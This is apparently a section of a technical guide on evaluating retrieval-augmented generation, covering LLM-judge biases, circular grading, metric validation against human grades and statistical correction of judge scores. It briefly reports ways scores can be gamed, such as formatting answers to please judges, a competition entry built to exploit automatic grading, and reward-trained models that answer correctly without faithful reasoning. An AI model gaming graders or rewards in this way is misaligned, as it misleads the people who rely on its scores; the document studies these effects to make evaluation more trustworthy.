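All five judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off one at least 88 percent of the time, so they weren't just counting words. Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of the five. Four of the judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it only 57 percent of the time on average, so any gain in readability seems too small to explain the judges' preference. A developer could therefore raise a system's scores by adding bullet points, even if they matter little to readers.

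There is less evidence about confident wording, and none of it comes from RAG. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models graded answers to job interview questions. A small Llama model gave the lowest mark to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow." The paper suggests that the judge marked the answer down because "I try to" signals a lack of confidence. But the judge's output cited a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of such a short answer.

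If RAG judges penalise hedging, they would discourage replies such as "I think it's 14 days, but please check", even when the evidence is uncertain. A developer could test this by adding "I think" to a sample of correct answers and grading them again.

### The order of the answers

When a judge compares two answers, the order in which it reads them can affect the result. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models give more attention to the start of a text. Metrics that grade one answer at a time, such as Ragas faithfulness, avoid this order effect.

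When an LLM judge compared two sets of answers that both came from LightRAG, their win rates could differ by more than 30 percentage points depending on which set came first. When one set was both longer and first, GPT-4o-mini gave it 90 percent of the wins. Judges built on four other models also favored one set of LightRAG answers over the other.

The length and order of answers can distort a judge's comparison of two systems. Under the usual method, LightRAG beat ordinary RAG by 72 percent to 28, but LightRAG's answers were usually longer and were always shown first. When Zeng and colleagues corrected for length and order and averaged over repeated trials, ordinary RAG came out slightly ahead.

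Soumik, by contrast, found almost no order effect in any of the five judges. Differences between the tests may explain this. Soumik used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so a tie was the obvious verdict. The method Zeng and colleagues criticise forced the judge to pick a winner between two answers of similar quality, so even a slight preference for the first could decide the result. In one of Ayyagari's comparisons, between models of clearly different strength, swapping the order didn't change the overall winner. Order probably matters most when the systems are close in quality, which is also when developers most need a reliable comparison.

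### Does a judge favour its own model?

An LLM judge might score text from its own model family higher because the style is familiar. But a higher score doesn't prove bias, because that family's answers may be better.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, designed a RAG experiment to separate the two explanations. For each question, they had a model change one fact in the source passages that the answer depended on. In one example, the original passages said that attendance in the women's basketball league rose by 48 percent in Caitlin Clark's first season, and the altered ones said 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered from the altered passages. The same three models then checked every answer against the original passages, without knowing which fact had changed. A judge should therefore flag any answer that repeated "35 percent".

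The main analysis covers 275 questions. In the table, F1 combines each judge's precision and recall in flagging answers that contained the planted error.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 85.3 | 79.7 | 82.4 |
| Grok | 83.4 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | 87.8 | 81.4 | 87.9 |

F1 averaged 84.4 when a model judged its own answers and 83.4 when it judged another model's. This one-point gap is weak evidence for or against self-preference, because the two averages cover different mixes of answers. Grok's answers were the hardest for every judge to evaluate, partly because Grok refused to answer more often.

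Selvam and Ghosh compared different judges' verdicts on the same answer, subtracting the average verdict of the other two judges from that of the model that wrote it. Among answers that contained the planted error, judges caught it 0.5 percentage points less often in their own answers than the other judges did (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). Results for a single model can mislead because they also reflect how good it is at catching errors in general. Gemini's detection rate on its own answers was 6 points higher than the other judges', but it was also the best at catching errors in GPT's and Grok's answers.

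One clear difference remained among answers that avoided the planted error: judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. A person reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none that were genuine. In 22 cases the judge had found a different, real error. For example, one answer avoided the planted claim about the US financial regulator but credited the regulator with an accounting rule that came from another body. Of the other three cases, two were mistakes in the labels and one was unclear.

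Selvam and Ghosh conclude that the labels were too narrow, since they recorded only the planted error while the judges looked for any error. The 4.3-point difference is therefore not evidence that judges raise fewer false alarms about their own model. Mild favouritism is still possible, because if most of the flags were correct, a judge that raises fewer of them about its own model's answers may be missing real errors. One person did the review, and the 25 cases weren't chosen to estimate how common each outcome is.

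The experiment does not support the claim that judges broadly overlook their own model's factual errors in RAG. It used only one model from each company, so it can't show whether the same holds for other models in a family. Self-preference may also be stronger when judges grade style or overall quality, where they have no source to check against. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) similarly found that models showed little preference for passages they had written when using passages to answer questions, although earlier studies had found self-preference in grading.

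### Why agreement among judges is not accuracy

Using several judges seems a natural way to cancel out individual biases. Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, did this to compare how well small language models write answers in a Russian-language RAG system. They tested 12 possible judges and chose GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4.7. The three judges' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, which means that nearly all the variation in scores came from differences between the answers rather than between the judges.

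The panel's high agreement, which the researchers cite as evidence that it is reliable, was partly a result of how they selected the judges. One criterion was how closely a judge's scores correlated with the average of all 12, so a judge that noticed an error the others missed would have scored worse on it. GPT-5, for example, made no mistakes in separating good answers from bad ones, but its answer relevance scores correlated with the average at 0.84. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that did make mistakes, reached 0.92.

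Baturova and colleagues also checked the judges' accuracy, but their test was easy. They made the bad examples by combining a question with an answer, a reference and a passage from other questions. Eight of the 12 judges separated the bad examples perfectly from the good ones, but that doesn't show they could catch Answer B's wrong deadline.

Two of the three judges, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, were also among the models being graded, though the Qwen3-8B answers came from a compressed version of the model. These two ranked first and second for correctness, with scores of 0.73 and 0.72. Their answers may have been the best, but readers can't tell without human grades or a separate panel of judges.

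Judges agree on wrong verdicts partly because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, they carry about as much information as

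$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391)$, or about 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

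Choosing judges from different companies may not be enough to fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and that neither model family nor prompt style fully explained the shared errors. For the laptop question, a whole panel might accept Answer D's claim about three-day refunds because it sounds plausible, and adding more judges with the same weakness would only make that wrong verdict look more certain.

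### When a system contains its own grader

Circularity arises when developers build a system with the same model, prompts or facts they later use to grade it. Suppose the shop has a judge check each reply for unsupported claims and block any that fail. If the same judge then grades the replies that got through, it will tend to approve them all, including those it passed by mistake.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated this with 75 search systems from TREC 2024. They reordered every system's results by relevance grades from UMBRELA, TREC's LLM-based passage grader, then used Kendall's tau to compare UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human one.

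| Systems compared | Tau before reordering | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |

The fair comparison for 0.63 is 0.84, not 0.89, because the full set includes 15 weak systems that any grader could identify. Circularity also isn't the only reason for the low figure among the top ten. Agreement on the top 20 was only 0.51 before the reordering and fell by 0.07 afterward. The human grades covered only 27 questions, so some of the disagreement near the top may be chance.

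After reordering, the scores were far too high. UMBRELA's grades put 12 systems above 0.95 out of 1 for ranking quality, while human grades put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72.

*Insider Knowledge* found that systems sharing the grader's facts and prompts could reach scores of 0.97 to 0.99, which the researchers do not regard as real gains.

A good reply to this criticism is that a useful way of checking answers is also a useful way of improving them. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reordering consistently improved the systems' results by human grades as well. One actual competition entry applied a similar method to the organisers' baseline and moved it from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking. But another entry, which its team designed to exploit automatic grading, came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. Developers can therefore use evaluation methods when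 they build a system, but they need a different grader to find out whether the system has improved.

An LLM judge also limits how much improvement a test can detect. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) points out that a system loses marks when it is right and the grader is wrong. This applies to human graders too, but it becomes a practical problem when the systems under test use models as good as the judge or better.

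### Programmatic metrics can be gamed too

Programmatic metrics avoid most of these errors. Token recall doesn't depend on prompt wording and isn't biased towards a particular model, and anyone can check it by counting words. Embedding metrics are harder to inspect, but they are also repeatable if the developer keeps the same network.

A repeatable metric can still be inaccurate or easy to exploit. Repeating a sentence can distort ROUGE, and copying the source raises K-Precision. A developer can find such weaknesses from the formula alone. A system with access to the reference answers would get perfect exact-match scores, so circularity isn't limited to LLM judges.

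*Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined a related problem in three RAG models trained with rewards only for their final answers. The models answered accurately but often failed to use the retrieved evidence properly in their reasoning. The paper argues that such rewards give a model no incentive to reason faithfully. A reward for the final answer does not measure how the model reached it, whether a formula or a judge does the scoring.

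Gaming is easier to detect with a programmatic metric because its scoring is transparent. If recall rises, a developer can list the newly matched words and see whether they answer the question. A judge may give a reason for a higher score, but as the Mistral update showed, the explanation may not match the score.

### Remedies

The best protection against circularity is to keep some test facts secret. The shop could ask its support staff to write extra questions and answers that the developers never see. *Insider Knowledge* recommends blind evaluation, in which developers submit a system to a platform that holds the test data. Secrecy works less well if a language model wrote the facts, because a system built on a similar model may produce the same ones. People should therefore write at least some of the facts without a model's help.

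Developers can check further with a held-out judge, one they never use while building the system. In Ayyagari's study, 12 of 15 expected results between pairs of models held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. A held-out judge may still share the first judge's mistakes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement.

Developers should also record the exact model version, prompt and settings behind every score. An open model is safer in this respect because the developer can keep a copy, while a company can withdraw a hosted one. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison when an older Gemini model disappeared from the platform.

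Zhang and Yang suggest that a developer run both the old and new judges on a fixed set of examples before switching, which takes about 200 calls. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the developer should regrade all the old answers. If its scores have only shifted up or down, a simple adjustment is enough. The examples should come from the shop's own questions, since a judge can work well on one task and fail on another.

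Repeated runs show how much of a difference is noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five, with the rate of changed verdicts published next to the score. But repetition can't remove a bias present in every run, and Yang and colleagues found that combining repeated verdicts adds little when their errors are correlated. Repetition also can't make up for too few questions, which Ayyagari found was the main reason neighbouring models in a ranking were hard to separate.

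In pairwise comparisons, developers should give the judge both orders of the answers. Zeng and colleagues average the two scores and allow ties. They also ask the system with the shorter answer to write a longer one, until the two are within ten words of each other. This makes the comparison fairer, but the judge then grades answers that users would never see. Soumik combined swapped orders with a detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance, so developers need to test a remedy on the judge they plan to use.

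## What agreement with human graders proves about a metric

Before relying on a metric, developers need evidence that its score measures the quality they care about. The usual evidence is an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's grades capture the quality that matters.
2. The metric's scores correlate with people's grades.
3. Therefore, the metric measures that quality.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. In a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. But a teacher who compared the shoe sizes of two ten-year-olds would learn nothing about which one reads better. In tests of RAG metrics, question difficulty can play the same role as age.

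### The Orange study

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, ran a typical test of this kind at Orange, a French telecommunications company. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's business documents, along with reference answers, and marked the passages that contained the information. One RAG system, which used GPT-3.5 to write its answers, responded to every question. Two employees then graded the answers on this scale:

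| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | True and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | True, but lacks something useful or includes too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference has the information |
| 2 | False |
| 1 | Off topic |

The scale combines correctness, completeness and relevance in one number and leaves out faithfulness. On the laptop question, Answer C would get a 4 for omitting the fee. Answer D would lose at most one grade for its unsupported sentence about refunds, and only because the sentence is irrelevant. The scale also ranks an unnecessary "I don't know" above a false answer, a sensible choice that another company might make differently. A metric that correlates with these grades therefore tracks one company's idea of a good answer.

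The two graders' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, which Brabant uses as an estimate of the highest correlation a metric could achieve. The true limit is probably higher, because the study compared metrics with the average of the two grades. If the graders' errors were independent, a perfect metric would correlate with that average at about 0.96.

The metrics came from the software libraries Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. RAGChecker's reference-based scores, particularly recall (its measure of completeness), correlated most strongly with the grades. METEOR, the translation metric from 2005, also correlated surprisingly well. Faithfulness and hallucination scores, which don't use the reference answer, correlated only weakly. With 96 answers, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79, so the study can separate strong metrics from weak ones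 but can't rank metrics with similar correlations.

Brabant argues that a poor correlation is still useful because it rules a metric out as a measure of the quality that people graded. This is mostly right, but the result applies only to that quality. The graders weren't asked about faithfulness, so the faithfulness scores may still measure it well. A good metric can also correlate weakly if nearly all the answers are equally good, so a developer should check that the grades vary before discarding a metric.

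### A metric that tracks only difficulty

The study's central warning concerns its use of a single system. Brabant imagines a metric that scores how easy each question is and never reads the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this metric would correlate with people's grades. Here is how it might score two systems at the laptop shop:

| Question about | Ease score | Grade, system 1 | Grade, system 2 |
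|---|---|---|---|
| Return deadline | 0.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Restocking fee | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Missing charger | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Laptop bought abroad | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **3.5** | **2.5** |

The correlation between the ease score and the grades is 1.00 within each system. But the metric gives both systems 0.6, even though people rate system 1 a full grade higher on every question. Pooling the eight answers doesn't expose the problem, because the correlation is still 0.91.

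One of the real metrics showed signs of this problem. RAGChecker's claim recall scores only the retrieved passages, not the system's answer, yet its correlation with the grades was close to 0.7. A more direct measure of retrieval, the share of the marked passages' words that the search found, reached only 0.35. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone explains the higher figure and suggests that claim recall partly reflects how hard the question is, or how easily a model can extract the answer. Two systems that retrieved the same passages but used different language models would get the same claim recall, even if their answers differed.

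*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) analysed machine translation metrics from a 2024 competition, including two that lack the information needed to judge a translation. One reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. The other reads only the translation. The table shows Pearson correlations with human grades for English-to-German translation.

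| Metric | All translations pooled | Averaged within each source text |
|---|---|---|
| Source text only | 0.262 | 0.000 |
| Translation only | 0.306 | 0.298 |
| BERTScore | 0.201 | 0.229 |
| BLEU | 0.149 | 0.196 |

On the pooled data, the metric that isn't given the translation beats both BERTScore and BLEU. It appears to work by detecting which texts are hard to translate. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found it to be the best existing trained model for predicting that difficulty.

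### Comparing answers to the same question

To remove the effect of difficulty, Brabant recommends collecting answers to the same questions from at least two systems. The researcher can then correlate the metric with people's grades separately for each question and average the correlations. The imaginary ease score would show no relation to the grades, because it never varies within a question. Alternatively, people can choose the better of two answers to each question, and the researcher can count how often the metric scores that answer higher. With only two systems, correlating within each question adds no information beyond this count, because any two points lie on a straight line.

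Correlations within a question can be unstable when there are only a few answers. If every answer is perfect except one with a trivial flaw, that flaw dominates the result. Dilanni and Deutsch instead compute the score difference between each pair of translations of the same text, then correlate the metric's differences with the human graders' across the whole data set. A small difference then has little influence, and the source-only metric still gets zero.

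A researcher can also average each system's scores over all the questions and correlate the averages. This removes the effect of question difficulty if every system answers the same questions, but one very bad system can distort the result. Suppose people give five systems average grades of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, and a metric gives them 51, 49, 50, 49 and 51. The correlation is zero. Adding a sixth system with a grade of 40 and a metric score of 30 raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric's scores for the first five still don't correlate with people's grades. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that outliers had this disproportionate effect in translation research and could create false confidence in a metric. A high correlation between system averages is also weak evidence that a metric scores individual answers well, as the nugget scores at TREC showed.

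Comparing answers within a question doesn't remove every misleading influence. The translation-only metric still has a correlation of 0.298, higher than BERTScore's and BLEU's, although it can't check whether a translation is accurate. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it mainly detects fluency and style. A RAG metric that rewarded long or polished answers could pass the same test, so researchers have to check for these effects separately.

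If a developer plans to compare small revisions of one system, a metric's success in separating an excellent system from a terrible one is weak evidence that it can distinguish those revisions. Human grading also takes more work as systems are added. Two people grading 96 answers from each system produce 192 grades for one system and 576 for three.

### High correlations in German law exams

*BenGER* (May 2026) shows how several explanations can fit the same correlation, though it covers German legal case solutions rather than RAG. Its human-graded sample has 15 cases with three solutions each: one by a person without AI, one by a person using AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution. The table shows how various metrics correlated with the reviewers' average grade.

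| Metric | Correlation with people | Number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.70 | 45 |
| ROUGE | 0.68 | 45 |
| METEOR | 0.72 | 45 |
| MoverScore | 0.85 | 22 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 15 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.32 | 22 |

The results do not show that counting words generally works better than using embeddings, because MoverScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, has the highest correlation, and the metrics were tested on different numbers of solutions. All six metrics scored the 15 solutions written by language models, and on those the correlation was 0.70 for BLEU, 0.85 for MoverScore and −0.01 for sentence embeddings. Sentence embeddings therefore still do poorly when the metrics are compared on the same solutions, but 15 solutions are so few that the 95 percent interval for BLEU's correlation runs from about 0.29 to 0.89.

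BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR may correlate highly with the reviewers' grades because the reviewers and the metrics used the same reference. The reviewers graded each solution with a rubric that refers to an expert's model solution, and the metrics counted the words each solution shared with that model solution. *BenGER* points out that any competent grader can be expected to show some correlation in this situation.

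Standard legal wording probably also contributes. German law students learn to state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and give a result, citing the relevant statute. Two good solutions to the same case will therefore share many phrases. In such exams, shared wording can be a reasonable sign that a solution has found the right legal issues, even though a metric that counts words doesn't assess the reasoning.

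Length may also contribute to the correlations with human grades, because a longer solution has room to cover more issues and match more of the reference's words. Llama-4 averaged 691 words per case and got the lowest average score from the benchmark's LLM judge, while Opus 4.7 averaged 1,422 words and got the highest. When the researchers controlled for length, the correlations weakened but did not disappear. The table also pools solutions to 15 cases, so differences between the cases could affect the correlations, as they could in the Orange study.

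The benchmark also compared metrics with the LLM judge instead of people, and this comparison suggests that the results depend on the type of question. ROUGE's correlation with the judge's scores was 0.69 on the same set of cases but only 0.25 on short legal questions. The short questions require a yes or no with a brief explanation, so one word can make the whole answer wrong.

*BenGER* also tests whether the judge is biased towards text that resembles the reference. The judge's score minus the human grade correlated negatively with word overlap, between −0.43 and −0.54. The researchers take this as evidence against such a bias, because the judge rewarded overlap less than people did. But the same pattern would appear if the judge used a narrower range of marks than people did. It would then score good solutions too low and bad ones too high, and good solutions tend to have more overlap.

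Editing answers can test explanations for a metric's agreement with graders that a correlation can't tell apart. A researcher could reverse the conclusion of one good solution and pad another with repetition. A valid measure of legal quality should fall sharply after the reversal and shouldn't rise after the padding. Answer B is an edit of this kind, and METEOR barely penalises it.

### Errors in human labels

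The usual argument also assumes that people grade accurately. In *BenGER*, three reviewers graded each solution, and their highest and lowest grades differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. *BenGER* cites an earlier study in which 23 graders marked 15 law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Random errors by graders make a metric look worse than it is. Suppose a judge is right about 95 percent of answers and the human labels are right about 90 percent. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 86 percent of answers, including the few that both get wrong. But errors that graders and the judge share make the judge look better. If both tend to accept Answer D's plausible claim about refunds, their agreement on it counts as evidence for the judge.

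In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the human labels of two data sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each label records whether the article supports everything in the summary. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the same summaries. Two people then reviewed all 41 cases in QAGS-C where the label and the two models didn't all agree, and the first 100 of 242 such cases in SummEval.

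When both models opposed the original label, the final decision favoured the models in 71 percent of cases in QAGS-C and 87 percent in SummEval. When only one model opposed the label, the decision favoured Gemini about three quarters of the time if it was the one that disagreed, but favoured GPT in only 1 of 12 such cases in QAGS-C and 3 of 10 in SummEval.

These figures show that the labels contain errors, but they probably overstate how often the models were right. The reviewers, two of the study's own researchers, saw each model's verdict, its explanation and the words it flagged, and a persuasive explanation may have influenced them. If the reviewers still disagreed after a discussion, a majority vote settled the case, with the original label and each model's verdict counted alongside the reviewers' votes. Two models that agreed therefore needed only one reviewer's vote to overturn the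 original label.

The selection of cases also favoured the models. Nobody reviewed summaries on which the models and the label agreed, so the reviewers could correct labels that made the models look wrong but couldn't find errors that all three shared. After the corrections, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7 to 96.2 percent. A fairer review would include a random sample of the cases where all three agreed and hide the source of each verdict from the reviewers.

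### How unevenly researchers validate metrics

Even good human grades are hard to compare between studies. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, surveyed how researchers had validated metrics for generated text. Most of the papers that introduced a metric reported good agreement with people, but they tested different things:

| Metric | Original task | Statistic | What they compared |
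|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Translation | Pearson | Whole systems |
| ROUGE | Summaries | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | Whole systems |
| METEOR | Translation | Pearson | Systems and single texts |
| BERTScore | Translation, captions, paraphrases | Pearson, Kendall | Systems and single texts |
| Prometheus, an LLM judge | Long answers | Pearson | Single texts |

A correlation calculated across system averages can't be compared directly with one calculated across individual texts. None of the five was first tested on RAG answers, so a developer who uses one for RAG assumes that the results carry over.

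Later tests often contradict each other. Oliva and colleagues describe a 2013 study of news summaries in which ROUGE-1, which counts single words, agreed with people less than the other ROUGE variants did. A 2017 study with different data found that it agreed the most. In another study, people preferred summaries by GPT-3, but reference-based metrics tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less. Better references can also change the outcome. ROUGE-L correlated better with people's grades of faithfulness after researchers replaced the original reference summaries with ones by freelance writers.

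The choice of graders matters as well. One large comparison in the survey, covering 20 data sets, found that language models' verdicts consistently correlated better with non-experts' verdicts than with experts'. This is a particular concern for specialised RAG systems. A judge of legal answers that agrees with law students may still miss mistakes a practising lawyer would notice.

Oliva and colleagues criticise the original validation of Ragas because only two people graded the answers. Two people can't show how much graders in general would differ, but the test was also easy, and adding graders wouldn't have changed that. To interpret a claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement", a developer needs to know who the graders were, what they graded, how many answers and systems the test included, and whether the correlation is for single answers or averages.

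### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer can have people grade some of the system's answers instead of relying on someone else's validation. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, uses these grades to estimate how far an LLM judge's scores are too high or too low, then corrects the judge's score on a much larger set of answers.

Suppose a judge passes 82 percent of 2,000 answers from the shop's system. People grade a random 200 of those answers, with these results:

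| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 138 | 22 | 160 |
| **Judge fails** | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 144 | 56 | 200 |

On this sample, the judge passes 80 percent and human graders pass 72 percent, so the judge's pass rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 82 percent gives a corrected estimate of 74 percent.

To find the margin of error, let $J$ be the judge's pass rate on all $N$ answers, $b$ its bias on the $n$ answers that people graded, and $d$ the share of those on which the judge and people disagree. With the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate and its 95 percent interval are

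$$(J - b) \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{J(1-J)}{N} + \frac{d-b^2}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is 0.82, $N$ is 2,000, $b$ is 0.08 and $n$ is 200. The 28 disagreements make $d$ equal to 0.14. (The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are separate, but the overlap makes little difference here.)

| Method | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 answers | 82% | ±1.7 points |
| People alone, 200 answers | 72% | ±6.2 points |
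| Judge corrected by people | 74% | ±5.3 points |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and the most misleading. It shows how precisely the developer knows the judge's pass rate, which isn't the same as the share of good answers. Grading more answers with the same judge would narrow the interval without making the estimate more accurate.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports millions of simulated tests in which there was no real difference. Standard statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives, while tests with the correction kept them at the intended rate.

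In the shop's case, the correction removes the bias but adds only a little precision. Without the judge, people would have to grade about 272 answers instead of 200 to get the same interval of ±5.3 points, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts add as much precision as about 72 more human grades. Running the judge on more answers would barely narrow the interval, because about 90 percent of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 answers that people graded.

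A worse judge could even make the estimate less precise. With 40 disagreements instead of 28 and the same 8-point bias, the interval would be ±6.3 points, slightly wider than with human grades alone. A refinement called power tuning deals with this by giving the judge a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{estimate} = 72 + w \times (82 - 80)$$

The 72 is the pass rate from the human grades on the sample, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on all the answers minus its pass rate on the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate of 74, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge. The data determine the weight, which is higher for more accurate judges. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, power tuning is never worse than using the human grades alone if the sample is large enough. With very few human grades, the correction can make the estimate worse,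 so the paper's software requires at least 15.

The correction also depends on some conditions:

- People must grade a random sample. If they grade only suspicious answers, they will get the wrong estimate of the judge's bias.
- The developer shouldn't use the same grades to improve the judge. A prompt adjusted to fit those 200 answers may make more mistakes on the other 1,800.
- Each system needs its own sample, unless there is good reason to think that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. A judge that favours long answers will be more lenient towards a wordy system.
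- The human grades must be right, because the method corrects the judge to match them. If people overlook false claims about refunds, the corrected estimate will include the same mistake.

### What ARES adds, and what its tests show

*ARES* applied prediction-powered inference to RAG in 2023. ARES has a language model write questions and answers from the developer's documents, including deliberately bad answers, and uses them to train small judge models for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. The judges score each system, and ARES uses a set of human-graded examples to correct the scores. The researchers tried sets of 25 to 400 examples and concluded that at least 150 were necessary.

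*ARES* first tested its method on artificial systems, made by mixing correct and wrong examples in known proportions. The nine systems had success rates from 70 to 90 percent, in steps of 2.5 points. Using a judge with 300 human grades ranked them more accurately, on average, than using 1,350 human grades alone. This task was easier than judging real systems because the wrong answers and passages came from elsewhere in the same document or from unrelated documents.

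The researchers also tested how well the method estimates faithfulness on real generated text, using 200 human grades for each of two data sets. On a set of conversations, the method estimated 47.8 percent and the true figure was 45.8, although the judge was right about only 62.5 percent of the answers. The human grades could have come this close without the judge or the correction. By the formula above, they would give a narrower interval alone than when combined with a judge that makes this many errors. On a set of news summaries, where the judge was 84 percent accurate, the method estimated 83.5 percent and the true figure was 85.9.

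A test on existing RAG systems used strict recall, a programmatic score equal to the share of answers that contain the reference answer, as the true value of answer relevance. The method's intervals for answer relevance averaged 6.1 points wide and contained that value more than 95 percent of the time. This shows that the method can predict strict recall, but not that it can predict how people would grade the answers.

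*ARES* also used its human-graded examples both to decide when to stop training the judges and to make the correction, which could make the judges look slightly more accurate than they are on new answers. The judges also did badly in settings that differed from their training data. A judge trained on English questions had a Kendall's tau of only 0.33 when ranking systems in other languages, and 0.28 when the task changed from text to code. Newer judges may do better, but a developer would still need human grades from the new setting to find out.

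### Using both kinds of metric to choose answers for review

A random sample is the right way to estimate a judge's bias, but it may contain few of the errors that a developer wants to fix. Comparing a programmatic score with the judge's verdict could help find them, because the two fail for different reasons. Here is what each combination might mean for the laptop question:

| Word overlap | Judge | Possible explanations |
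|---|---|---|
| Low | Pass | A good paraphrase, such as Answer A, or a lenient judge |
| High | Fail | One wrong detail, as in Answer B, or an overly strict judge |
| High | Pass | A good answer, or an error that both missed |
| Low | Fail | A bad answer, or a good one with a faulty reference |

A person would begin with the first two rows. The method can't catch errors that both scores miss. If the judge overlooks Answer B's deadline, B gets a pass as well as high overlap, so nobody reads it. Replacing word overlap with a check of the figures would expose the conflict, because B would fail that check for lacking "14 days". A judge is therefore best paired with a metric that catches the mistakes the judge is likely to make.

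No published study seems to have tested whether this finds more errors than reading the same number of answers at random. The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), which evaluates models that explain compiled computer programs. It traces conflicts between LLM judges and traditional metrics to poor references and to valid answers worded differently from the reference. Many conflicts may therefore not come from errors by the judge, but they would still help a developer find references that need repair.

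The same study shows that disagreement among human graders is a poor guide to an LLM judge's errors. The three human graders differed by two points or more on 253 of 1,233 outputs, and the LLM judges' average differed from the human score by at least that much on 149. Only 23 outputs were in both groups, fewer than the roughly 31 expected by chance. The human graders disagreed mainly about outputs of middling quality, while the LLM judges often erred by scoring fluent but unsupported claims too highly.

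A developer can't directly use the error rate among answers selected for review as the rate for the whole system. Suppose the two scores conflict on 500 of the shop's 2,000 answers, and a person reads 100 of those and 100 of the rest. If 40 percent of the conflicting answers and 5 percent of the others are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 22.5 percent. Weighting each group by its real size gives the correct estimate for the whole system, 13.75 percent. *Know Or Not* (2025), a toolkit for testing how systems handle questions that their documents can't answer, also samples from separate groups of answers, but does so to ensure that people grade answers from every version of the system under test.

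*chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes a RAG system evaluated with both kinds of metric. The system searches more than 30,000 documents for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The evaluation software computes exact match, F1, ROUGE and embedding similarity. It can also use an LLM to judge whether an answer is correct, given the question and a reference.

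However, Egan and colleagues used only the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to compare correctness when choosing the language model that writes the answers. The judge gave its highest scores to two open-weight models from OpenAI, which were also faster than the models the team used through OpenAI's own service. Preferring the judge was reasonable, since word overlap can give correct paraphrases low scores, but publishing the overlap scores too would still have been useful. If the two kinds of score ranked a pair of models in opposite orders, the team could read those models' answers to find out whether the cause was wording, length or a mistake by the judge.
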